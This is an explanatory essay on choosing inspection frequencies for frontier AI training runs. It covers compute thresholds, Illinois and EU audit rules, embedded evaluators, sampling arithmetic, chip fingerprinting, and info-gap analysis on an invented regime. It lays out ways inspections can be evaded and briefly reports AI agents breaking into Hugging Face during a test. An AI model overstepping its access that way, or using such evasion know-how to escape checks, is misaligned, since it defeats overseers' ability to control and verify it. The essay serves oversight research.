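# How often to inspect AI training runs when the evasion rate is unknown

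## The inspection problem and the quantities in it

When an outside body inspects an AI company's training runs, it checks whether the company built its models according to a stated rule. Whoever sets up the inspections, such as a state legislature or a group of treaty partners, must decide how many runs to inspect. Inspecting every run is expensive and mostly burdens companies that comply, while inspecting only a few is cheaper but misses violations. The right number depends on how many companies secretly break the rule, which the inspector does not know. Decision theory has several methods for choosing without this knowledge, and game theory adds others for cases where companies adjust their behavior to the inspector's.

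### Training runs and the rules on them

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, passes data through it on specialised chips, and changes the weights slightly at each step to improve the outputs. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Frontier runs produce the most capable current models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, while lawmakers in Illinois chose runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs 10¹⁹ operations a second and would need 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, to reach the Illinois figure. Only a few companies can pay for a run of that size, and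 the chips are in buildings that an inspector can visit.

An inspector who plans to examine a quarter of all runs must first decide whether later stages of training count as separate runs. After pre-training, the first and longest stage, developers usually fine-tune the model on narrower data and train it with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives higher scores for good attempts. The Illinois definition adds the operations of these later stages to those of the original run.

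A rule can use a compute threshold to trigger duties or to set a ceiling. Existing laws use it to trigger duties, as in Illinois at 10²⁶ operations and in the European Union at 10²⁵, where the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than that carries systemic risk. A treaty could use it as a ceiling. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) take as one of their test cases an agreement that no data centre may conduct a training run above an agreed size. They use size as a proxy for danger because they think AI safety is too poorly understood to base a treaty on it directly.

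Other rules concern reporting and safeguards. A developer may have to publish risk assessments when it releases a model, or tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours, as in Illinois. It may also have to protect its model weights from theft, and to write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Inspectors need different evidence for each kind of rule. Records of chip use may be enough to show whether a run exceeded a ceiling. To decide whether a company followed its own safety procedures, inspectors have to rely on documents, interviews and their own judgement. A visit could easily miss a neglected safeguard even if it would almost surely expose an oversized run.

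### Who inspects, and how often

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, originally Senate Bill 315, sets the most definite inspection frequency now in law. From 1 January 2028, a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to do so. California and New York have similar laws on frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is a private body. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require the review to take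 place on its own premises and restrict note-taking. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The Act does not explain why the interval is a year. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and gives no reason for the three months either. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, sets similar intervals, with a risk report at least every 90 days and an outside auditor at least once in a calendar year. The annual audit probably comes from company accounting, since the Act refers by name to that field's "generally accepted auditing standards", but that is a guess.

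An annual audit requirement also does not set the share of training runs that are inspected. Every large developer is audited, but the Act lets the auditor decide how many of a company's runs to examine, and requires only that the report describe the method. If a company conducted eight runs and its auditor examined the records of two, the audit rate would be 100 percent for companies but 25 percent for that company's runs.

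The European Union, by contrast, set no inspection schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may demand access to the model, including its source code. It can conduct an evaluation when the provider's documents do not settle whether the provider complied, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, roughly a hundred times the top Illinois penalty. A provider can thus estimate the possible fine for a detected violation, but it cannot work out from the Act how likely an evaluation is.

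Evaluators who work inside the companies are the newest arrangement. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

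Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work under such terms and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the commentator thezvi. Another assessor, Transluce, describes a six-week stay in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will make two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the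 fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse models during training, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

Four months and six weeks specify how long a team stays, but an inspection frequency also requires the date of the next visit and the share of runs the visitors will examine. OpenAI mentions longer-term engagements in the future. METR came closer to a schedule with its earlier review of several developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it intends to repeat periodically whether or not a company has just released a model. Reviews should not depend on releases because a company can use a powerful model internally for a long time before the public sees it. But "periodically" could mean every quarter or every other year.

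Researchers who design verification schemes have written more about methods than about frequency. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident and continuous automated monitoring of what changes fastest. They argue that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company alters its systems, so findings should lapse once the conditions behind them no longer hold. This is a reason not to rely on a purely annual audit of safeguards. The argument is weaker for a rule about the size of a run, because a finished run's operation count doesn't change.

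Treaty inspectors would deal with governments as well as companies. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections of data centres could begin at once, with inspectors who count chips and install cameras. They also describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier confirms the register, for example by rerunning part of the declared work, and checks that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The share of work rerun is an inspection rate, but their summary does not specify it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines six layers of verification, ranging from security features in chips to interviews with staff, and its summary gives no frequency either. Both proposals concentrate on making checks possible, which is reasonable while much of the technology does not exist.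 The next question is how many checks to make, and arms control has one well-known case of how governments answered it.

### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors, and at one stage asked for twenty visits a year. The Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for espionage. In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he could accept two or three a year. Early in 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven and went no lower. Khrushchev later withdrew his offer. That August the three governments signed a treaty in Moscow that banned tests in the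 atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left underground testing legal and included no on-site inspections.

Seismology influenced the figures. As American scientists lowered their estimate of how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions, Washington could ask for fewer visits. But neither seven nor, certainly, three followed from the science alone. Both numbers reflected how much intrusion Moscow would accept and how few visits the US Senate might tolerate.

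Suppose, for illustration, that 70 ambiguous tremors occurred in a year. Three visits would cover about 4 percent of them and seven would cover 10 percent. Whether that difference was worth the loss of a full ban depends on how likely the Soviet government was to cheat, whether a 10 percent chance of a visit would have deterred it when a 4 percent chance would not, and what a team could find once it arrived. The negotiators never agreed on the area a team could search or who would serve on it, although seven narrow searches by badly chosen teams might have been worth less than three good ones.

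### Inspection rate, evasion rate and detection probability

Those considerations correspond to three quantities. The inspection rate, *q*, is the fraction of declared training runs that inspectors examine in a year. A declared run is one the developer has reported, so inspectors can select it. The evasion rate, *r*, is the fraction of training runs that secretly break the rule. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that an inspection finds a violation when there is one.

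Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, checking that declared uses of computing power comply and checking that no undeclared uses exist. A higher *q* helps only with the first task, because inspectors draw runs from the declared list. To find undeclared runs, a state would depend on other means, including whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

Published evidence, much of it about access, gives good reason to think that *d* is below 1 for present-day inspections, but doesn't establish its value. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR, according to Reuters. The limits are tighter at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property,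 and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

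Time and volume also limit detection. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels of assurance and hold that an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible and that the best current practice reaches the lowest. An auditor at that level relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide, and so is poorly placed to find something the company wants to hide.

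The complaints about OpenAI concern assessments of how models behave and how safeguards perform, so *d* may not be low for every rule. It could be considerably higher for a check of a run's size against a ceiling.

### Four reasons why the evasion rate is unknown

The small number of developers is one obstacle to estimating *r*. If companies conduct 40 runs a year between them, one extra violation raises *r* by 2.5 percentage points. Runs at the same company also share managers and policies, so 40 runs from a handful of companies carry less information than 40 independent cases would. More data accumulates slowly, and the companies may have changed by the time it arrives.

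Inspectors also have no history to draw on. A tax authority can use decades of past returns to set its audit rate, but the first auditors under the Illinois Act will start in 2028 with nothing comparable, and the Commission's powers are only months old. Inspections will fill part of this gap as they accumulate.

Because violations are secret, the inspection record contains only the ones that inspectors found. A year without findings is consistent with an honest industry, but also with one whose violations all occurred in runs that inspectors misread or never opened. Even a long record therefore supports only loose limits on *r*.

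The last obstacle is that companies may respond to the inspection rate. A developer that weighs the gain from a violation against the fine may evade when inspectors look at one run in ten and comply when they look at half. For such a developer, *r* depends on *q*, so an estimate of *r* made under one inspection rate may be wrong under another, however good the data. If an inspector raises *q* because last year's evasion was high, the old estimate may no longer apply, and cutting *q* after a clean year may bring evasion back.

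These obstacles call for different remedies, so it helps an inspector to know which one matters most. Better statistics can correct for missed violations if *d* is known, but responding to incentives requires a model of what developers want.

### A running example

The regime in the table is invented so that different methods can be applied to the same numbers. None of its figures are estimates for a real industry.

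| Quantity | Value in the invented regime |
|---|---|
| Declared training runs a year | 40 |
| Detection probability, *d* | 0.8 |
| Inspection cost per declared run | 10*q*² million dollars |
| Harm from each undetected violation | 500 million dollars |
| Harm from a detected violation | None, because detection averts it |
| Evader's gain if undetected | 50 million dollars |
| Evader's result if caught | Loses the gain and pays 150 million dollars |
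| Evasion rate, *r* | Unknown |

The cost line spreads the inspection budget over all 40 declared runs, inspected or not, so the whole programme costs 400*q*² million dollars. At *q* = 0.1 the inspectors examine four runs for $4 million, or $1 million each. At *q* = 1 they examine all 40 for $400 million, or $10 million each. The price per inspection rises because qualified inspectors are scarce and a larger programme has to bid for them. Brundage and colleagues list rapidly increasing the number of competent audit providers among the field's most urgent challenges, but the cost curve used here has no source.

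The example's penalty of $150 million lies between real penalties. It is fifty times the highest fine per violation in Illinois and about equal to the European maximum for a company with a turnover of 5 billion. The example assumes that detection averts all the harm, which favors the inspector because violations would have to be found before they did any damage. It also assumes that all violations occur in declared runs and that inspectors never accuse a compliant developer.

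With these figures the inspector's expected loss for the year, in millions of dollars, is

L(*q*, *r*) = 400*q*² + 20,000*r*(1 − 0.8*q*).

The first term is the cost of inspecting. In the second, 20,000*r* is the harm if nobody inspected (40 runs, a fraction *r* of them in violation, 500 million in harm per violation), and the bracket is the share of violations that escape. The sum excludes fines and the evader's gains. For now, *r* is treated as fixed, whatever the inspector does.

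Take an inspector who is choosing between ten inspections a year and twenty:

| Evasion rate | Expected loss at *q* = 0.25 | Expected loss at *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $185 million | $220 million |
| 5 percent | $825 million | $700 million |

The second ten inspections cost more than they save if 1 percent of runs break the rule, but save a net $125 million if 5 percent do. The two programmes break even at an evasion rate of 1.875 percent, or three violations in four years in a regime of this size.

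## What a given inspection rate catches and what it reveals

Suppose two of the 40 runs in the invented regime break the rule, an evasion rate of 5 percent, and the inspector picks ten runs at random. The chance of finding at least one of the two is one minus the chance of missing both.

### The chance of finding a violation

With perfect detection (*d* = 1), the inspector finds a violation whenever the sample contains one. Ten of the 40 runs are in the sample and 30 are outside it, so the first violating run is outside with probability 30/40. If it is, 29 of the other 39 places are also outside, and the second violating run escapes with probability 29/39. The product is 0.56, which leaves a 44 percent chance of finding at least one violation. For *N* runs, *V* of them in violation and *n* inspected, the general formula is

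P(at least one found) = 1 − (ways to choose *n* runs from the *N* − *V* compliant ones) / (ways to choose *n* runs from all *N*).

Statisticians call this sampling without replacement, because the inspector never picks the same run twice.

At *d* = 0.8 an inspection misses one violation in five. The sample contains neither violating run 56 percent of the time, exactly one 38 percent of the time and both 6 percent of the time. The chance of finding nothing is therefore 0.558 + 0.385 × 0.2 + 0.058 × 0.04 = 0.637, and the chance of finding something drops to 36 percent. With *V* violating runs, the chance of finding nothing is approximately (1 − *dq*)^*V*, which is 0.64 here, because the inspector both picks and recognises a given violating run with probability *dq* = 0.2.

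Arms control has long relied on this calculation. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies it to satellites that might carry nuclear warheads. The paper describes the result as well known and as the basis of many verification regimes, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Like the invented regime, the satellite proposal assumes that inspectors never accuse a compliant party, which it would achieve by measuring anything suspicious a second time.

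The chance of catching a violation depends much more on the number of inspections than on the fraction inspected. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a client checks whether a company tampered with the training it sold. If the company altered 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation, checking ten random blocks, or 1 percent of the total, detects the tampering about 65 percent of the time. If 10 percent of 40 training runs break the rule, checking ten random runs, or 25 percent of the total, catches at least one violation only slightly more often, 70 percent of the time, assuming inspections never miss a violation.

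When a regime has few runs, inspectors therefore need a high inspection rate to be confident of finding anything. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors question researchers to test whether they understand the work AI systems did for them. They calculate that if 5 percent of projects would fail, auditors need 45 random audits for a 90 percent chance of catching a failure, which is more than the number of training runs in the invented regime. Their figure assumes a large pool of projects. With two violations among exactly 40 runs, an inspector needs 27 inspections for the same chance if detection is perfect, and 35 if *d* = 0.8. In the invented regime, 35 inspections cost $306 million, compared with $25 million for ten.

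### Developers that break the rule every year

A developer that breaks the rule in one run each year has to escape a new draw each time. If the draws and the inspectors' misses are independent from year to year, the chance of catching it within *k* years is

1 − (1 − *dq*)^*k*.

At *q* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.8, the chance that inspectors have caught the developer at least once is 20 percent after one year, 67 percent after five and 89 percent after ten. On average, they first catch the developer in the fifth year, after four undetected violations and $2 billion in harm. Doubling the inspection rate to 0.5 lowers the average number of undetected violations to 1.5 and the average harm to $750 million.

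| Inspections a year | Annual cost | Chance of finding at least one of two violations, *d* = 1 | The same, *d* = 0.8 | Chance of catching a yearly violator within five years, *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4 million | 19% | 16% | 34% |
| 10 | $25 million | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 20 | $100 million | 76% | 64% | 92% |
| 40 | $400 million | 100% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The figures in the last column are too high if the inspectors' method can never reveal some kinds of violation. Suppose the method always exposes four kinds of violation out of five and never exposes the fifth. If all five are equally common, *d* is still 0.8 on average. But if a repeat violator sticks to one kind, the chance of catching it within ten years at *q* = 0.25 is 75 percent instead of 89, and more years of inspection cannot raise that chance above 80 percent.

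### Sampling chips instead of runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) brought the calculation into AI policy with a proposal to sample chips. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would record a fingerprint of the piece of neural network in the chip's memory at random moments. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and an inspector who later examined the chip could match the fingerprint to a run. One fingerprint on one chip would be enough to expose a forbidden run.

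Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, *s*, to inspect in each monitoring period of *T*ₘ days. Written in two steps, it is

*h* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ))

*s* = (*T*ₘ / *T*) × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *h*).

*H* is the size of the run in operations, *a* the operations that one chip performs in a day, *T* the length of the run in days and *C* the number of chips the developer owns. The run therefore occupies a share *H*/*aTC* of the developer's chips. The other factor in *h* is the chance that a chip used in the run has recorded at least one fingerprint, if it records *f* a day on average. Their product, *h*, is the chance that inspecting one random chip exposes the run, and it corresponds to *r* × *d* in the inspection of training runs. The second line gives the number of inspections needed to raise the overall chance to *p*, spread over the length of the run.

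In one of Shavit's cases, a developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, carries out a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over a year, the run occupies 314 chips, or 0.31 percent. With one fingerprint every ten days and a monitoring period of 30 days, a chip in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding a fingerprint, so *h* is about 0.3 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of catching the run, inspectors then need 771 inspections a year, or about 63 in each period. Catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, a little above the Illinois threshold, with the same probability takes 60 inspections a year.

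Checking fewer than 1 percent of the chips gives 90 percent confidence, while checking 25 percent of the runs gives only 36 or 44 percent. This is because a large run leaves traces on hundreds of chips, any one of which can reveal it, but appears only once in a list of runs. Shavit finds that spreading the run over more time on fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. The formula's guarantee covers only runs at least twice the permitted size, because fingerprints from before a run crosses that size don't prove a violation.

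Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to monitor AI chips worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as in the earlier case, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites more recent data from the research group Epoch AI that put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which doubles the number of inspections if the other assumptions hold. But larger runs require fewer inspections, roughly in inverse proportion to their size, so catching a run of 10²⁶ operations would take only about 47,000 inspections a year, or about 50 inspectors.

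These figures assume that the firmware exists and that the chips use it. Shavit acknowledged that developers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. He also saw no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

Later proposals kept random sampling but applied it to chip locations and to the computation itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that US officials draw serial numbers at random and require the owners to send in those chips at short notice. This checks where a chip is but not what it computed. Baker and colleagues describe sampling parts of the computation. An inspector would choose random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training, and rerun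 the training between them to check that it produces the declared result. Baker and colleagues warn that sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Where only a few points in a record are false, they prefer a quick test of every segment to a thorough test of a few.

*SciCheck* (2026) reports an experiment that tested the formula. The researchers partly fabricated training runs, and a verifier reran ten random segments of each. When a tenth of the segments were false, the formula predicted that at most 35 percent of runs would pass, and between 31 and 49 percent did. When half were false, none passed. The 49 percent was mostly due to bad luck in the draw, since the ten picks in that set missed every false segment in 47 percent of runs, although the exact probability of this was 30 percent. The verifier almost always caught a false segment when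 it reran one, so *d* was close to 1, at least for the crude fabrication in this experiment.

Two other proposals rely less on sampling. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture all the traffic into and out of a computing cluster for inspectors to analyse later. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between chips, so that a chip could exchange data quickly only with a small group of, say, 128 others. Inspectors could then rule out a large training run by checking the wiring, without seeing any code. The limits might also prevent some permitted uses, such as models that process images or video.

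### What a clean record rules out

An inspector who finds no violations in ten inspections can use the same formula to work out how many violating runs there could still be. For any assumed number of violating runs, the formula gives the probability that all ten inspections find nothing. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the inspector can rule out any number for which this probability is below 5 percent.

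Even with perfect detection, an inspector who checks ten of 40 runs and finds no violations cannot rule out nine with 95 percent confidence. If nine runs broke the rule, all ten inspections would miss them 5.2 percent of the time. If ten did, the figure would be 3.5 percent, so the inspector can rule out ten. The evasion rate could therefore be as high as 22.5 percent after a clean year. At *d* = 0.8, the inspector cannot rule out eleven violations, or 27.5 percent. With perfect detection and twenty clean inspections, the inspector still could not rule out four violations, and would have to examine 38 of the 40 runs to be 95 percent confident that none broke the rule.

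Several clean years together give stronger evidence than one, provided that the underlying rate stays the same. If each run breaks the rule with probability *r*, then *n* inspections with perfect detection all come back clean with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. This equals 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*r*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials. Ruling out an evasion rate of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 clean inspections, or 30 years at ten inspections a year. If inspections find only 80 percent of violations, it takes 375 inspections, or more than 37 years.

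At *d* = 0.8, the inspector would need 200 clean inspections in a row to establish from the record alone that the evasion rate is below 1.875 percent, the break-even point between ten and twenty inspections a year. That would take 20 years at ten inspections a year and ten years at twenty, or longer if compliance is correlated among runs at the same company.

### Why detected cases understate evasion

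Even when inspections find violations, the count is lower than the true number. At *q* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.8, inspectors find one violation in five on average. Dividing the cases found by the number of runs inspected, instead of by all runs, corrects for *q* but not for *d*. One violation in ten inspections suggests an evasion rate of 12.5 percent if *d* is 0.8, but 50 percent if *d* is 0.2.

The violations inspectors miss probably also differ from the ones they find. Brundage and colleagues conclude from auditing in other industries that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They argue that an AI auditing regime must either state openly that it does not cover some kinds of deception or require unusually deep access and testing. If careless violations are easier to find than hidden ones, a list of detected cases will make evasion look rarer and less deliberate than it is.

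In *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a statistical correction for violations that inspectors miss. He uses one equation for the chance that a company or taxpayer breaks the rule and another for the chance that a particular inspector notices. An inspection produces a finding only if both happen, so the probability of a finding is the product of the two. An inspection without a finding may mean compliance or a missed violation, and the model gives weight to both possibilities. Feinstein estimates the two equations together from the whole inspection record.

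The data contain only the product of the evasion rate and the detection rate. To separate the two, the model must include something that affects detection but not compliance, such as which inspector was assigned the case. Suppose two inspectors receive tax returns at random, and one finds evasion in 8 percent of them and the other in 4 percent. Since their taxpayers are alike on average, the second inspector must be missing at least half of the evasion. The true rate is 8 percent if the first inspector misses nothing and 10 percent if that inspector misses a fifth. Comparing the inspectors doesn't establish which rate is correct, so the final estimate depends partly on assumptions about how much the best inspectors miss and about the mathematical form of the two equations.

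Random audits deal with a different bias, which arises because tax authorities usually audit returns that look suspicious. The share of those audits that find evasion does not show how common evasion is among all taxpayers. A random sample is representative, and the US Internal Revenue Service has used such samples to measure compliance since the 1960s, with a break in the 1990s. For the tax year 2001 it examined about 45,000 individual returns. A sample that large would measure a 5 percent rate of detected evasion to within about 0.2 percentage points, but it would still miss evasion that the auditors could not see. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) found that random audits missed much of the evasion that rich taxpayers carried out through offshore accounts and certain private businesses. The Internal Revenue Service therefore combines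 its random audits with detection-controlled estimation.

There are only about a dozen frontier developers, too few to provide enough data for either method. At an evasion rate of 5 percent, ten random inspections a year would find nothing in 64 percent of years. Feinstein's method also needs many inspectors whose cases overlap or are randomly assigned. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which provides some overlap, but OpenAI's four assessors study different questions for different lengths of time and were not randomly assigned. If one team reported more problems than another, the difference could be due to the company, the team or the question.

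The detection probability may be easier to learn than the evasion rate, because researchers can create violations to test it. The *SciCheck* experiment did this with fabricated runs. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company tests whether its own controls would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage research. An outside inspectorate could ask cooperating developers to plant violations, then count how many its teams found. If they found 24 of 30, *d* would probably lie between about 0.6 and 0.9. Planted violations may be easier to find than violations that a developer has a strong reason to hide, so this range could be too high for the cases that matter most.

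### The assumptions behind these figures

The calculations so far assume a fixed evasion rate, so they would be wrong for developers that break the rule more often when they expect fewer inspections. They also assume that violations are randomly distributed across the list of runs. This second assumption matters when inspectors visit some companies or sites more often than others and an evader can choose the ones they visit less. If every run is equally likely to be inspected, the chance of detection is the same wherever the violations are.

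Using a single value of *d* treats every violation as equally easy to find, although an evader may prefer the kind that inspectors find hardest to recognise. The formulas also hold only if the timing of violations is independent of the timing of inspections. If a developer can break the rule just after the inspectors leave, an annual visit finds less than the formulas predict.

The formulas also require a complete list of runs, or of chips in Shavit's version. Nuclear inspections are a discouraging precedent. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that an early nuclear safeguards system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system considerably, and Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger version.

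For AI, the list is easiest to complete for the largest data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that data centres with 100,000 advanced chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. It lists 1,000 chips as uncertain and says that sites with fewer than 100 would probably be hard to find. At the chip speed used in the first section, 1,000 chips would need about eight years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, so a secret run of that size would probably need a data centre large enough for inspectors to find. They would still have to search hard. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner, but the facilities it identified from public sources held only 15 percent of the total.

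If one of the two violating runs from the start of this section is missing from the list of 40, the chance that ten inspections find a violation falls from 36 percent to 20 percent. If both are missing, even inspecting all 40 would find no violation.

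## Choosing the rate by info-gap analysis

Inspection records can take decades to show how often developers break the rule, but an inspector has to choose an inspection rate in the first year. Info-gap analysis lets the inspector choose without a reliable estimate of the evasion rate. The inspector sets the largest tolerable loss, then looks for the inspection rate that keeps the loss within that limit over the widest range of evasion rates. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method from earlier work on the reliability of machines, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. The central question in both is how wrong the data and models can be before a decision stops giving an adequate result.

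The calculations below assume, like those so far, that developers break the rule equally often whatever the inspection rate.

### Three inputs and a curve

The method needs a loss model, a family of sets of possible evasion rates, and a tolerable loss. For the invented regime, dividing the yearly loss by 40 gives the loss per declared run, in millions of dollars:

ℓ(*q*, *r*) = 10*q*² + 500*r*(1 − 0.8*q*).

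The sets start from an estimate of the evasion rate, say 1 percent, which may be little more than a guess. For each horizon of uncertainty, *h*, the set contains every evasion rate within *h* of the estimate. At *h* = 1 percentage point it runs from 0 to 2 percent, and at 3 points from 0 to 4 percent. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, give the two axioms that such sets must obey. Contraction requires the set at *h* = 0 to contain only the estimate, and nesting requires each set to include every set at a smaller horizon. The inspector assigns no probabilities to the rates in a set and puts no upper limit on *h*, so the inspector doesn't have to know how wrong the estimate is.

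The tolerable loss, *K*, is the most the inspector will accept per declared run. The robustness of an inspection rate is then the largest horizon at which the loss stays within *K* for every evasion rate in the set:

*ĥ*(*q*, *K*) = max { *h* : ℓ(*q*, *r*) ≤ *K* for every *r* within *h* of the estimate }.

Plotting *ĥ* against *K* for one inspection rate gives its robustness curve. The curve starts at zero robustness and slopes upward, because an inspector who accepts a larger loss can accept a larger error. If the evasion rate is 1 percent, inspecting 20 percent of runs gives the lowest expected loss, $4.6 million per run. An inspector who will accept no more than that has no margin for error, since any evasion rate above 1 percent pushes the loss over the limit. Ben-Gad and colleagues criticise maximising expected utility on unreliable estimates of military threats for the same reason.

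Fox and Thompson (2007), in *Risk and Uncertainty in Bio-surveillance having Imperfect Detection Rates*, express the horizon as a percentage error in the initial guesses and apply it to airport screening. They require at least 75 percent of the performance of complete screening. Screening half the passengers meets this requirement only if the guesses are exactly right. Screening 60 percent allows the guesses to be wrong by 20 percent, and screening 70 percent allows them to be wrong by 50 percent. The guesses are purely illustrative and include a 70 percent chance that a given object is a threat.

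### The most robust rate in the invented regime

The loss rises with the evasion rate, so only the highest rate in each set matters. Setting ℓ equal to *K* and solving for *r* gives the highest evasion rate that an inspection rate can withstand:

*R*(*q*) = (*K* − 10*q*²) / (500(1 − 0.8*q*)).

The numerator is the tolerable loss minus the cost of inspections. The denominator is the harm per run if every run broke the rule. Robustness is *R*(*q*) minus the estimate. The estimate is the same for every inspection rate, so the most robust rate is the one with the largest *R*(*q*).

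| Inspection rate | Withstands, *K* = $5 million | Withstands, *K* = $10 million | Withstands, *K* = $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 2.00% | 3.00% |
| 25% | 1.09% | 2.34% | 3.59% |
| 50% | 0.83% | 2.50% | 4.17% |
| 75% | Over the limit | 2.19% | 4.69% |
| 100% | Over the limit | 0% | 5.00% |

Raising *q* shrinks both the money left over and the harm that escapes. *R*(*q*) peaks where the two effects balance. Differentiating and setting the result to zero gives

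*q*² − 2.5*q* + 0.1*K* = 0, so *q* = (2.5 − √(6.25 − 0.4*K*)) / 2.

At *K* = 10, the square root is 1.5 and *q* is 0.5. Substituting the solution into *R*(*q*) gives *R* = *q*/20, so inspecting 50 percent of runs withstands an evasion rate of up to 2.5 percent. For any *K* of 15 or more, the most robust choice is to inspect every run.

| Tolerable loss per run | Tolerable loss a year | Most robust inspection rate | Withstands evasion up to | Clean years needed to show that evasion is below that level |
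|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $200 million | 22% | 1.1% | About 38 |
| $10 million | $400 million | 50% | 2.5% | About 7 |
| $15 million | $600 million | 100% | 5% | About 2 |

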